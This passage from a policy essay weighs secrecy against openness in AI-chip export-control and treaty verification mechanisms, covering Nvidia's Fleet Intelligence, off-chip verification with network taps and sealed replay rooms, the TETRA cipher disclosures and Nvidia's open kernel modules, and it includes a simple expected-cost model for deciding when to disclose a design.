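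A smuggler who reads the agent's code learns which readings it sends and in what format, so he can compile a version that sends false temperatures or a false address. Secrecy would hardly have stopped him, because he controls the computer the agent runs on and could watch what it does. Only the GPU's signed measurements are hard to forge, and they show that the firmware is genuine, not where the chip is. The smuggler can also stop the agent or cancel its enrolment with a single command. When the service was still voluntary, Jacobs thought this made it a poor tool against smuggling, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. Now that some customers must use it, a machine that stops reporting should at least attract attention. Martin reports that Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites.

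An honest customer gets more from the published code. He can confirm that the agent only reads data, write a sample of its output to a local file, and check it for anything he objects to. A rival state such as China would get the same reassurance about the agent but none about the firmware, where a backdoor would do more damage. Petrie and Aarne point out that Nvidia already lets customers without an outside connection check attestations locally. China could therefore run the check itself, but it would still have to accept Nvidia's decision about which measurements counted as correct.

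### Checks outside the chip

The remaining arrangement does not require a chip that both sides trust. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft, assumes that each state will distrust any processor it did not make, even after inspecting it. The draft calls the host state the prover and the inspecting state the verifier.

1. **Capture.** The request enters the data centre through an optical fibre. A splitter, which is little more than two fused strands of glass, sends a copy of the light to a network tap. The answer leaves by the same fibre, and the tap gets a copy of that too.
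2. **Commitment.** The tap cuts the traffic into blocks without interpreting it and computes a hash of each. Only the hashes leave the building. They commit the prover to the data without revealing it.
3. **Cross-check.** The prover has its own copy of the traffic, computes the same hashes, and confirms that the verifier's tap sent nothing else. The prover's equipment also converts the tap's signal from light to electricity and back, which removes anything hidden in the colour or timing of the light. A second splitter lets the verifier confirm that the prover forwarded the hashes unchanged.
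4. **Challenge.** Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. Its choice enters a sealed room in the data centre through a link that carries light in one direction only.
5. **Replay.** The prover puts the original data into that room, where at least three small computer clusters check it. The prover trusts one of them, the verifier another and a third party the last. Each confirms that the data matches the hashes, then runs the AI model again to see whether it gives the same answer.
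6. **Disclosure.** The clusters compare their verdicts. If they agree, both states receive a short result, such as the challenged hashes and a pass. If they disagree, no verdict leaves the room and an investigation begins.

The replay needs fast AI chips, and neither side can guarantee that those chips are trustworthy. So a small trusted computer sends the inputs to a fast, untrusted computer but withholds the prover's claimed answer. The fast computer can't fake a match with an answer it has never seen. The trusted computer only has to compare the two answers, a job simple enough for a device that can be mathematically proven correct.

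Both states have to trust the splitters, the one-way links, the sealed rooms and the people guarding them. A splitter, which engineers can examine under a microscope, is far easier to inspect than a processor with billions of transistors. Unlike the other arrangements, this one needs no new chips and no help from Nvidia. The proposal aims for a system that states could install within weeks or months.

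Small leaks would remain. The verifier's computer could signal one bit by deliberately giving a wrong result, which blocks the disclosure. With an agreed limit of ten such faults a month, leaking a 256-bit key would take just over two years. In the other direction, the prover might smuggle results past the tap by radio or through the power lines. According to the proposal, such channels could realistically be held below a few thousand bits per second. At 1,000 bits per second, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but a single hidden user could read a chatbot's answers as fast as it wrote them.

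A cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof might eventually replace the sealed room. It lets the prover show that a computation was correct without revealing the data. One existing system needs about 803 seconds on one GPU to prove one pass through a model of 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Setting aside 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 would allow about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them succeeded, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that no more than 0.028 percent of requests broke the rules. At the 17 billion requests a day assumed in this example, that limit would still allow almost five million violations a day.

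Readers of the draft raised objections that its author has only partly answered. One argued that exact replay would force data centres to remove all randomness from their software. The author replied that popular programs for running models already produce repeatable results if the operator records details such as how many requests the machine handled together. The critic accepted this for running models but not for training them, where each step depends on all the earlier ones.

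False alarms are a harder problem. The sealed room would use AI systems to read conversations and judge whether someone had used a permitted model for a forbidden purpose, and these systems make mistakes. If they screened a million requests a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, they would raise 1,000 false alarms daily. A cheat with ten real violations could hope that the verifier had stopped taking alarms seriously. A simpler rule, such as a list of permitted models, would avoid most false alarms because a program can check it without judgement.

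Smugglers learn nothing useful from the published plans, since the system puts no mechanism in the chip for them to defeat. Without such a mechanism, the system also does nothing to stop them. It covers only data centres that the verifier knows about, and smuggled chips go to data centres that the verifier doesn't know about. The author concedes that someone must first keep track of where the chips are, and leaves that problem to others. A treaty that used this system would still need an inventory of chips, perhaps from the same location checks that export controls need.

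### Which arrangement suits which purpose

| Arrangement | What a smuggler learns | What a rival can check | What stays on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential inspection | Nothing, unless the rival tells him | The logic, and perhaps the layout | That the chips match the design, and that inspectors report what they find |
| Published guarantee processor, closed accelerator | How the rules work | The rules and every signed statement | That the accelerator has no hidden timer, and that the enclosure holds |
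| Published logic, secret in each device | Everything except each unit's key | The logic, the tamper response and the strength of the keys | That each unit matches the design, and that nobody copied its key |
| Open client, closed firmware and server | What the client reports | The client | The firmware, the reference values and Nvidia's verdict |
| Checks outside the chip | Nothing he can use | A random sample of the work that known data centres did | Optical parts, guards, and the list of data centres |

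A secret in each device is the best of the five arrangements against smugglers, if opening the enclosure costs more than the chips inside will earn. Fleet Intelligence is weaker but already exists, and it should catch careless customers and resellers who lack the skill to fake its reports. Designers could also keep some details of either one secret to slow attackers further, as long as nobody relied on the delay.

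For a treaty, checks outside the chip look the most promising in the near term, because neither side has to trust the other's chips. They are also the least intrusive for the chipmaker. Confidential inspection is a useful supplement for material that nobody can publish, such as a factory's layout files, but Britain's experience with Huawei suggests that it takes years and has to start again when the parts change.

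A guarantee processor with a published design and a different key in each device could help both to stop smugglers and to earn a rival state's trust. A smuggler would have to break into each device's enclosure separately, and the rival could read the rules that its chips would follow. The rival would still worry about the accelerator, whose design would remain secret, so it might insist on outside checks or keep its military computing on chips it made itself.

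The third premise is therefore too strong. It holds for a mechanism that smugglers can defeat on every device once they understand it, because no government can safely show such a design to a state that wants the smugglers to succeed. But if each device takes separate, expensive work to defeat, the same design can both stop smugglers and earn a rival state's trust. Nobody has yet built an enclosure for AI chips and shown that it meets that standard.

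## Whether early secrecy rules out later openness

Fleet Intelligence, the first mechanism to cover a large number of AI chips, keeps its firmware and server closed. According to the fourth premise, a government that chose secrecy to stop smugglers would still be stuck with it when a treaty became achievable. The most obvious obstacle to a later switch could be the stock of chips already in use.

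### Chips already in use

Petrie and Aarne estimate that once the manufacturer begins serious work on a new hardware mechanism, it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years for chips with the mechanism to replace those without it in developing the most advanced models. Adding the mechanism to all the leading chip designs might take one to four years, which they call a rough estimate because Nvidia doesn't publish its schedules. The older chips would then stay useful for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, or longer if growth in computing power slowed and new chips took longer to outnumber them.

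The old chips would still work even after that. A companion paper, Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), proposes a registry for such chips, because a state could otherwise stockpile them and train forbidden models outside the system.

A government that had to replace its mechanism once talks began might therefore not finish before they ended. But these figures are for new hardware. Disclosing an existing design requires no change to the chips, so a rival's engineers could start reading it the same week. The replacement time matters only if the old mechanism would not stay secure once disclosed, or if the rival reads the design and rejects it.

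Some replacements would also be quicker. Petrie and Aarne suggest plugging a separate device into servers that are already running. Each tray in Nvidia's 72-GPU rack has eight drive slots, some of which may be unused. However, an attacker could detach such a device more easily than one built into the chip. New firmware would be faster still, but it would rely on the chip's existing physical protection, and auditors would find it harder to confirm what firmware does on a proprietary chip.

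### Weaknesses, suppliers and suspicion

In the adapted version of Anderson's model, late disclosure helps smugglers more than early publication would, because nobody can repair flaws in finished circuits.

Disclosing the design could reveal existing flaws to hundreds more attackers, even if some already know about them. This would do little harm if defeating each device still took separate, expensive work. But if the mechanism relied on smugglers not understanding it, the government would have to choose between the treaty and its export controls, at least until it had replaced the chips.

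Suppliers are a more ordinary obstacle to later openness, because disclosing a mechanism may expose their proprietary technology. Petrie and Aarne list proprietary technology among the difficulties of building a mechanism into someone else's chip, and Aarne and Petrie warn that makers often integrate security features tightly with their other proprietary systems. If a government waits until a treaty is close to ask for permission to disclose, each supplier can hold out for a high price. Permission should cost much less if the government makes it a condition of the original contract, when the supplier still wants the business.

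The rival may also doubt that it is seeing the whole design, or suspect that the designers planted a weakness too subtle to spot. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the NSA planted such a weakness in two American encryption standards. They think a detailed international review, in which the designers justified every choice, could probably settle such doubts. This review should work best for firmware, software and the logic of a guarantee processor. Physical protection is a less established science and less suited to formal proof, so very suspicious states might accept only an enclosure that they had helped to design from scratch.

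But this last objection applies equally to a design published early. If the United States published an enclosure design tomorrow, Americans would still have designed it alone, and a state that insists on joint design would reject it however long it had been public.

A rival that distrusts a design could sometimes add its own hardware to it. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one country's enclosure inside another's, or sending all data through two security processors, one from each side, and locking the device if their outputs differ. They guess that this duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 percent of the chip's price to 10 percent. An extra enclosure might fit around existing equipment, but a second processor on the data path would be much harder to add.

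### The TETRA radio ciphers

TETRA is a radio system that police forces, armies, railways and power companies use in more than 100 countries. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) standardised it in 1995. ETSI published most of the standard but showed the four ciphers, TEA1 to TEA4, only to manufacturers and others who signed a confidentiality agreement. Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the responsible ETSI committee, defended this in Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. He said governments had strongly recommended secrecy, and he called obscurity "a way of maintaining security".

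Secrecy had also hidden how weak one of the ciphers was. TEA1 takes an 80-bit key but reduces it internally to 32 bits, which cuts the number of possible keys from about 10²⁴ to about 4.3 billion. Murgatroyd said export rules would have blocked anything stronger. The manufacturers knew about the reduction, but their customers generally didn't.

Researchers at Midnight Blue, a Dutch security company, bought a Motorola radio online, extracted the ciphers and found that a laptop could recover a TEA1 key in less than a minute. Their slides, *All Cops Are Broadcasting* (2023), suggest that the most capable adversaries probably already had the specifications, through theft or manufacturers in their own countries. If so, secrecy had mainly kept the ciphers from customers and independent researchers.

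By then ETSI had designed three replacements, TEA5 to TEA7, and it meant to keep those secret too. Murgatroyd agreed that ETSI could publish them without anyone's permission, but when asked why it didn't, he said he didn't know. Habit alone may be enough to keep a design secret, but in this case ETSI soon changed course. Customers, security specialists and some of ETSI's own members objected, and in October 2023 about 30 organisations agreed unanimously to publish all seven ciphers, according to Zero Day's *European Standards Body Votes to Release Secret Algorithms*. The seven included TEA2, which European police forces had paid for and kept for European use. ETSI (2023) acknowledged that public scrutiny lets people find and repair flaws before a cipher is in wide use. ETSI published the original four ciphers in July 2024 in *TETRA Air Interface Security, Algorithms Specifications; Part 1*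 (2024), about a year after the first public criticism.

Publication allowed people to check claims that users previously had to accept. Midnight Blue had noticed an oddity in TEA3, the version for emergency services outside Europe. Murgatroyd told Zero Day that British government cryptographers had said the oddity was harmless, and his interviewer replied that they would be expected to say so. Another cryptographer predicted that someone would publish an attack within a year.

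Alich, Askeland and colleagues, in *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, then examined the cipher in detail and found no practical attack, but they did find an unexpected weakness. The 80-bit part that processes the key splits into two 40-bit halves, so it repeats after roughly 2⁴⁰ steps when it could have run for 2⁸⁰. The cipher also takes in a counter that changes with each transmission. If that counter were at least 32 bits long instead of 29, the weakness would expose about three quarters of all keys to an attack faster than trying every key. The researchers write that the finding "certainly does not increase the trust in the cipher", and point out that TEA7, one of the new ciphers, accepts a 192-bit key but gives only 56 bits of protection. Buyers can now learn this before they choose TEA7, whereas buyers of TEA1 could not find out its real strength in advance.

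The official text of TEA3 described the cipher's startup incorrectly. Alich and colleagues noticed the error because they could compare the text with code that Midnight Blue had extracted from a radio. A rival state reading a late disclosure would need a similar way to check it against the devices.

The end-to-end encryption that users add when they need more protection stayed closed. ETSI's standard allows for this layer but doesn't include it. CCC's *The WHY, the How, the What*, a talk description published by the German hacker association, calls the products that provide it proprietary and hard to obtain. In August 2025 Midnight Blue reported that one version deliberately reduced a 128-bit key to 56 bits, according to The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025). ETSI replied that another industry body had produced the end-to-end encryption.

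The researchers also found that one of ETSI's earlier fixes didn't work, and that radio networks supporting several ciphers used the same network key for all of them. Someone who recovered the key through TEA1 could therefore read traffic protected by TEA2 or TEA3. Publishing better ciphers doesn't help a network that still accepts the old one, and an AI chip mechanism could fail the same way if old and new chips shared keys.

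TETRA is also mixed evidence for openness. Murgatroyd pointed out that, apart from TEA1's short key, the flaws Midnight Blue reported in 2023 were in the part of the standard that had been public for years.

### Nvidia's kernel modules

Nvidia's switch to open code is closer to the case of AI chips, and it was voluntary. A GPU's driver is the software that lets a computer use the chip, and its kernel modules are the part that runs inside the core of the operating system. In May 2022 Nvidia published the source code of its Linux kernel modules under licences that let anyone change and redistribute it. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Releases Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules* (2022) reproduces the announcement. Two years later Armstrong (2024), in *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules*, said the open version would become the default. According to Nvidia's driver documentation,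 Blackwell chips and confidential computing on Nvidia GPUs work only with the open version.

CUDA, the software that programmers use to run calculations on the chips, remained closed, and so did the firmware. Before the release, Nvidia had been moving work from the driver to the GPU System Processor, a small processor on the GPU that, according to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, can take over tasks the driver traditionally performed. According to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*, this processor's firmware for three generations of chips came to 62 megabytes of files whose source code nobody outside Nvidia can read.

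Nvidia says it moved the functions to improve performance, which is plausible because the processor has faster access to the rest of the GPU. But Nvidia opened the code outside the chip after moving some of that code's functions inside. A rival state offered a late disclosure would want to know whether the maker had first moved functions out of the code being disclosed.

The release also depended on hardware that Nvidia had already built into its chips. Nvidia says the open modules can't support chips older than its Turing generation because those chips lack the GPU System Processor, so their owners still have to use the closed driver. A chipmaker that doesn't think about disclosure until a treaty is close may find that it should have designed its chips differently.

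*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the release helped outsiders. The researchers studied confidential computing on the H100 without access to Nvidia's internal documents. Because the kernel modules were open, they could add their own monitoring code and follow commands to each of the chip's security processors. They also checked which of the chip's control registers remained exposed after its internal firewall came up, and reported their security findings to Nvidia.

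Gu and colleagues could not see what happened inside the processors, so they inferred it from the traffic and from Nvidia's talks and patents. The talks and patents didn't always agree. In a 2023 talk, Nvidia said that one processor performs attestation, but its patents describe a different one doing it. Gu and colleagues think the difference is unimportant for security because users have to trust both processors anyway, but a state asked to rely on those attestations might be less willing to dismiss it.

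There is no sign that Nvidia's release of its open kernel modules earned China's trust. Three years later, the Chinese regulator summoned the company over suspected backdoors. But Nvidia had published the code to make its chips easier to use with Linux, and inspecting open kernel modules can't rule out a backdoor in closed firmware. The case therefore can't show how China would respond to a disclosure that included the firmware.

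### Decisions that nobody can reverse

ETSI and Nvidia both moved from secrecy to openness, and neither could go back, because a maker can't make a design secret again once people have copied it. A maker can still publish a secret design later, as the NSA did with Skipjack. This favours waiting to publish when a government doesn't know whether a treaty will ever come, because it can keep the benefit of secrecy until it knows more.

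Waiting to disclose the design has two drawbacks. A leak can end the secrecy at any time, and the government then loses the benefit of secrecy without getting any credit for openness. Circuits also can't be changed once a chip is made, so a government that waits for a treaty will by then have several years' worth of chips whose circuits outsiders had no chance to improve.

The maker can at least decide again for each generation of chips. It could keep the design of today's chips secret and publish the next design before manufacture, provided the two don't share so much circuitry that the published design reveals how to defeat the older chips.

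### A one in five chance of a treaty

To see how these considerations combine, suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a treaty will become achievable while its current chips are in use, and measures all losses in the same arbitrary units.

If it publishes the design now, smugglers gain an advantage that costs it 30, whether or not a treaty follows. If it keeps the design closed and makes no preparations, it pays nothing unless the treaty comes. In that case it has to negotiate with suppliers, answer the rival's doubts and perhaps replace chips, and the delay costs 100. The expected cost is

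0.2 × 100 = 20.

The government could instead spend 5 now on preparing the closed design for disclosure. If this reduces the cost of delay to 30, the expected cost is

5 + 0.2 × 30 = 11.

That is the cheapest of the three choices, but it assumes that the mechanism still works once smugglers understand it. If the mechanism depends on secrecy, disclosure leads to a class break and most of the chips need replacing anyway. Preparation then reduces the cost of delay only to 90, and the expected cost is

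5 + 0.2 × 90 = 23.

The ranking changes with the chance of a treaty:

| Choice | 5% chance | 20% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Closed, unprepared | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| Closed, prepared | 6.5 | 11 | 20 |
| Closed, prepared, but dependent on secrecy | 9.5 | 23 | 50 |

Preparing a sound design is the best choice when the chance of a treaty is between about 7 and 83 percent. Preparing a design that depends on secrecy is never the best choice, because the government does better to save the 5 units if the chance is below 30 percent and to publish now if it is above 30 percent.

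Leaks make secrecy less attractive. Suppose there is an even chance that the design leaks early enough to cause the same smuggling losses as publication. This adds 0.5 × 30 = 15 to the expected loss from each closed option. The total rises to 35 for the unprepared design and 38 for the one that depends on secrecy, both worse than publishing now. The total for the prepared design is 26, which is only slightly better than publishing.

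The figure of 30 for publishing now may also be too high, because a mechanism sound enough to survive disclosure later shouldn't help smugglers much if it is published today. If the figure is only 8, publishing now is better than keeping the design secret while preparing it for disclosure, even if nothing leaks. The better the government prepares a design for disclosure, the less it gains by keeping it secret in the meantime.

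Even if the design were published early, the rival would still have to check that the chips matched it when the treaty came, a delay the example leaves out. If that delay also caused a loss of 30, the total loss from publishing now would be 8 + 0.2 × 30 = 14, slightly more than for the prepared secret.

The fourth premise is therefore true of a mechanism that depends on secrecy and mostly false of one that doesn't. A government can keep the second kind of design closed at first and open it later, though it may still have to replace the enclosure if the rival insists on designing that part jointly. How long the transition takes depends heavily on what the government does before the chips leave the factory.

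### Preparing a closed design for disclosure

The first step is to design the mechanism as if its design will be published. Petrie and Aarne's separate block for the guarantee processor makes this easier for the logic. Banning the look-alike cells that Dorschel and colleagues identified would also make it easier to inspect the silicon later. To test the enclosure, the government could give an independent team the full drawings and several devices, and measure how much effort each device takes to defeat. If the first device takes a year and the next ten take an afternoon each, the mechanism depends on secrecy.

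Under Aarne and Petrie's proposed review, the designers would have to justify each choice. Engineers who made those choices five years earlier may have left or forgotten their reasons, so it would be sensible to write the reasons down at the time. That last step is an inference from the proposal, not part of it.

The other three steps are also inferences, drawn from the obstacles described above. One is to secure disclosure rights before approving a mechanism. A government could require the maker and its suppliers to agree in writing that the government may show the design to treaty partners, and to specify the conditions under which it may publish the design. If a supplier refused, the maker could keep that supplier's component outside the block that checks the rules. Factories are likely to object most to disclosing the layout, so the agreement might let the rival's engineers inspect it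 only on the factory's premises.

A maker working before any treaty could also set aside sealed sample chips from each production run, so that inspectors could examine them later, when the rest of the run had worn out or been dispersed among data centres. For jointly monitored production, Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, and imaging some of those in detail. If 1,000 of the devices were altered, the sample would have about a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

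Samples that the United States had chosen and stored by itself would prove little. It would be better if a neutral country held the samples and the rival compared them with others it took from chips in use. Storing whole B200s for years would also be expensive. If the guarantee processor were a separate chip, the maker could store thousands of them for much less.

The last step is to record a cryptographic hash of the design files at manufacture. The hash doesn't reveal what the files contain. If the maker publishes it on the day production begins and discloses the files years later, the rival can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has altered the files since, for example to remove an embarrassing function just before handing them over.

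Two details make this more useful:

- **A random number in each file.** Without one, a thief who offered smugglers a stolen copy could use the published hash to prove that it was genuine. The maker adds a long random number to the file before computing the hash, and reveals the number only when it discloses the design.
- **Separate hashes for separate parts.** The maker computes one hash for the guarantee processor's logic, one for its firmware, one for the enclosure and so on, then publishes a single hash of the whole list. It can later disclose the list and one part, and the rival can check that part without seeing the others. The list also shows how many parts the maker has not disclosed.

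A hash shows that the files haven't changed, but not that they were accurate to begin with. A maker could commit to false drawings on the first day. Inspectors could detect this by comparing the drawings with the sample chips, which the factory would have built from the real drawings, but only if the differences are visible in the silicon.

Computing and publishing the hash would cost almost nothing, but the maker would have to do it early for it to be useful. A hash published a week before negotiations wouldn't rule out changes the maker had made the week before that. If the Chip Security Act becomes law, the Commerce Department could require a hash starting with the first chips that carry an approved mechanism, and decide later whether anyone may see the design.
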